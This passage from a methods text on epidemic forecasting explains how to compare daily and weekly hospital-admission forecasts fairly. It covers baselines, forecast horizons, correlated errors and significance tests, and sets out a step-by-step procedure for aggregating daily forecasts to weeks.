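| Friday's count | 110 every day | 10 |
| Each weekday's count from last week | 110 or 75 | 0 |
| Last week's total | 700 for the week | 0 |

A model with an average daily error of 15 would have a relative error of 0.6 if the data ended on a Sunday and 1.5 if they ended on a Friday. A same-weekday baseline removes this artefact. It is also the natural daily counterpart of the usual weekly baseline, because its seven values add up to last week's total.

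Even without a weekly cycle, a single day's count is a noisy basis for a weekly forecast. Suppose that the true rate is constant and each day's count varies independently around it with a standard deviation of σ. A baseline that repeats yesterday's count for seven days multiplies the noise in that count by seven, which contributes 49σ² to the variance of the weekly error. The noise in the outcome adds 7σ², for a total of 56σ². For a baseline that repeats last week's total, the variance is 7σ² + 7σ² = 14σ². The one-day baseline's typical error is therefore twice as large, so any model will look better against it than against the weekly baseline.

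Steady growth has the opposite effect, making the daily baseline harder to beat than the weekly one because it uses more recent data. If admissions rise by 2% a day and have just reached 100, next week's total will be 758. Repeating the last day gives 700, which is 8% too low, and repeating last week's total of 660 is 13% too low. Which baseline is easier to beat therefore depends on the place and the month, so no fixed factor can convert a relative WIS from one resolution to the other.

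### Matching the horizons

Despite the similar labels, a seven-day-ahead daily forecast has a longer average horizon than a one-week-ahead total, even when both start on the same day, because a total for days 1 to 7 is centred on day 4. If errors grow with the square root of the horizon, as Meakin and colleagues assumed for their baseline, the error at day 7 is 32% larger than at day 4. Comparing the two forecasts therefore puts the daily one at a disadvantage even before accounting for noise.

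Days 4, 11, 18 and 25 are the fairest single days to compare with weeks 1 to 4, because each is the midpoint of its week. Using them matches the average forecast horizon, but data for a single day are still noisier than data for a whole week.

Real calendars are less tidy. In the original US hub's format, a daily admission forecast submitted on Monday 19 October 2026 would have run for 28 days, from Tuesday 20 October to Monday 16 November. Those 28 days contain only three complete weeks from Sunday to Saturday:

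- 25 to 31 October
- 1 to 7 November
- 8 to 14 November.

A daily forecast made on a Monday omits the Sunday and Monday of the current week, and its last two days fall in a week that it covers only partly. An evaluator can fill in the missing Sunday and Monday with observed counts if those were available at the time. Otherwise, the first full week that both formats cover is the one that a weekly forecaster would call two weeks ahead.

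### Why 28 days are not seven times the evidence of four weeks

A four-week forecast provides 28 daily scores or four weekly scores per state, but the daily scores add much less evidence than their number suggests. The average of the 28 daily errors is one-seventh of the average of the four weekly errors. The two formats therefore give the same answer, with the same uncertainty, about whether a model tends to predict too much or too little over the month.

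The effect of correlation can be large. If *n* errors all have the same variance and correlation ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With *n* = 28 and ρ = 0.5, this is 1.9. Daily scores do add information about the variation within each week, but an evaluator who treated all 28 as independent would be far too confident about the model's average error.

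Standard significance tests don't solve this. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common one, the Diebold–Mariano test, has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for several places, and that forecasts at several horizons cause similar difficulties. Taylor and Taylor adapted the test to several places but applied it to each horizon separately. They had to use a different test, based on the methods' average ranks, for results averaged over horizons.

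The evaluator can also treat each forecast date as one observation, averaging the difference between two models' scores over all places and horizons, then examining how much this average varies from date to date. Successive dates are still related because a four-week forecast shares three of its target weeks with the next one, so resampling blocks of several weeks is safer than resampling single dates. A season then yields at most a few dozen observations, whether the forecasts are daily or weekly.

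### A procedure for a fair comparison

These problems have a common remedy, which is to convert the daily forecasts to weekly ones and hold everything else constant.

1. **Use the same weekly outcomes.** Both sets of forecasts need the same definition of the week and the same version of the final data. If the weekly outcomes include late reports that the daily ones leave out, the comparison measures the reports as well as the forecasts.
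2. **Match the forecast dates.** *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting* (2021) reports that the choice of forecast day can significantly affect the error. A forecast from Thursday should not compete with one from the previous Monday.
3. **Match the available data.** Both models should use archived real-time data that end on the same day. If the weekly series would in practice have been older, evaluators can run a second test with realistic delays. The difference between the two tests is the cost of waiting for the week to end.
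4. **Keep only the forecasts that both models made.** This means the same places, dates and target weeks. A pairwise tournament can handle gaps among many models, but a comparison of two resolutions doesn't need it.
5. **Add up trajectories, not quantiles.** The evaluator sums each simulated path by week and takes the same 23 quantiles that the weekly model supplies.
6. **Use one baseline for both.** The last complete weekly total is the obvious choice, with intervals based on past changes in weekly totals. The daily model should not have its own baseline.
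7. **Report each week ahead separately, on both scales.** Bracher and colleagues point out that scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate an average. Coverage should also refer to the weekly totals, because daily intervals can be well calibrated when weekly ones are not.

Step 5 rules out much of the existing record. Teams submitted daily admission forecasts to the original US hub as quantiles, so an evaluator would have to assume a correlation between days, ρ, to build weekly intervals. The evaluator could estimate ρ from each model's earlier errors, or repeat the analysis with several values and see whether the ranking changes. In the example above, the 95% interval ranges from ±104 to ±274 depending on ρ, so a close result would depend on the value chosen.

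The procedure shows which forecasts predict weekly totals better. It does not measure the value of daily detail, because two forecasts with the same distribution for the week get the same score even if only one of them correctly predicts that most patients will arrive by Wednesday. Measuring the value of daily detail requires a separate test on daily outcomes. A useful baseline for this test is the weekly forecast divided among the days in their usual proportions. In the state with 110 admissions on each weekday and 75 on each weekend day, a weekly forecast of 840 would become 132 for each weekday and 90 for each weekend day. If a daily model is no more accurate than this baseline, its daily detail adds nothing beyond the usual weekly pattern.

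Separating the effect of daily input from that of the model requires running the same model on both daily and weekly data. Nash and colleagues did this for 13 US states and found almost no difference after the first months of the pandemic. *Use of daily Internet search query data improves real-time projections* found a gain for influenza. Search data improved predictions partly because they were available immediately, while official figures came a week late, and using the search data by day instead of by week made the predictions even more precise. The two results are compatible because they concern different diseases, data and models.
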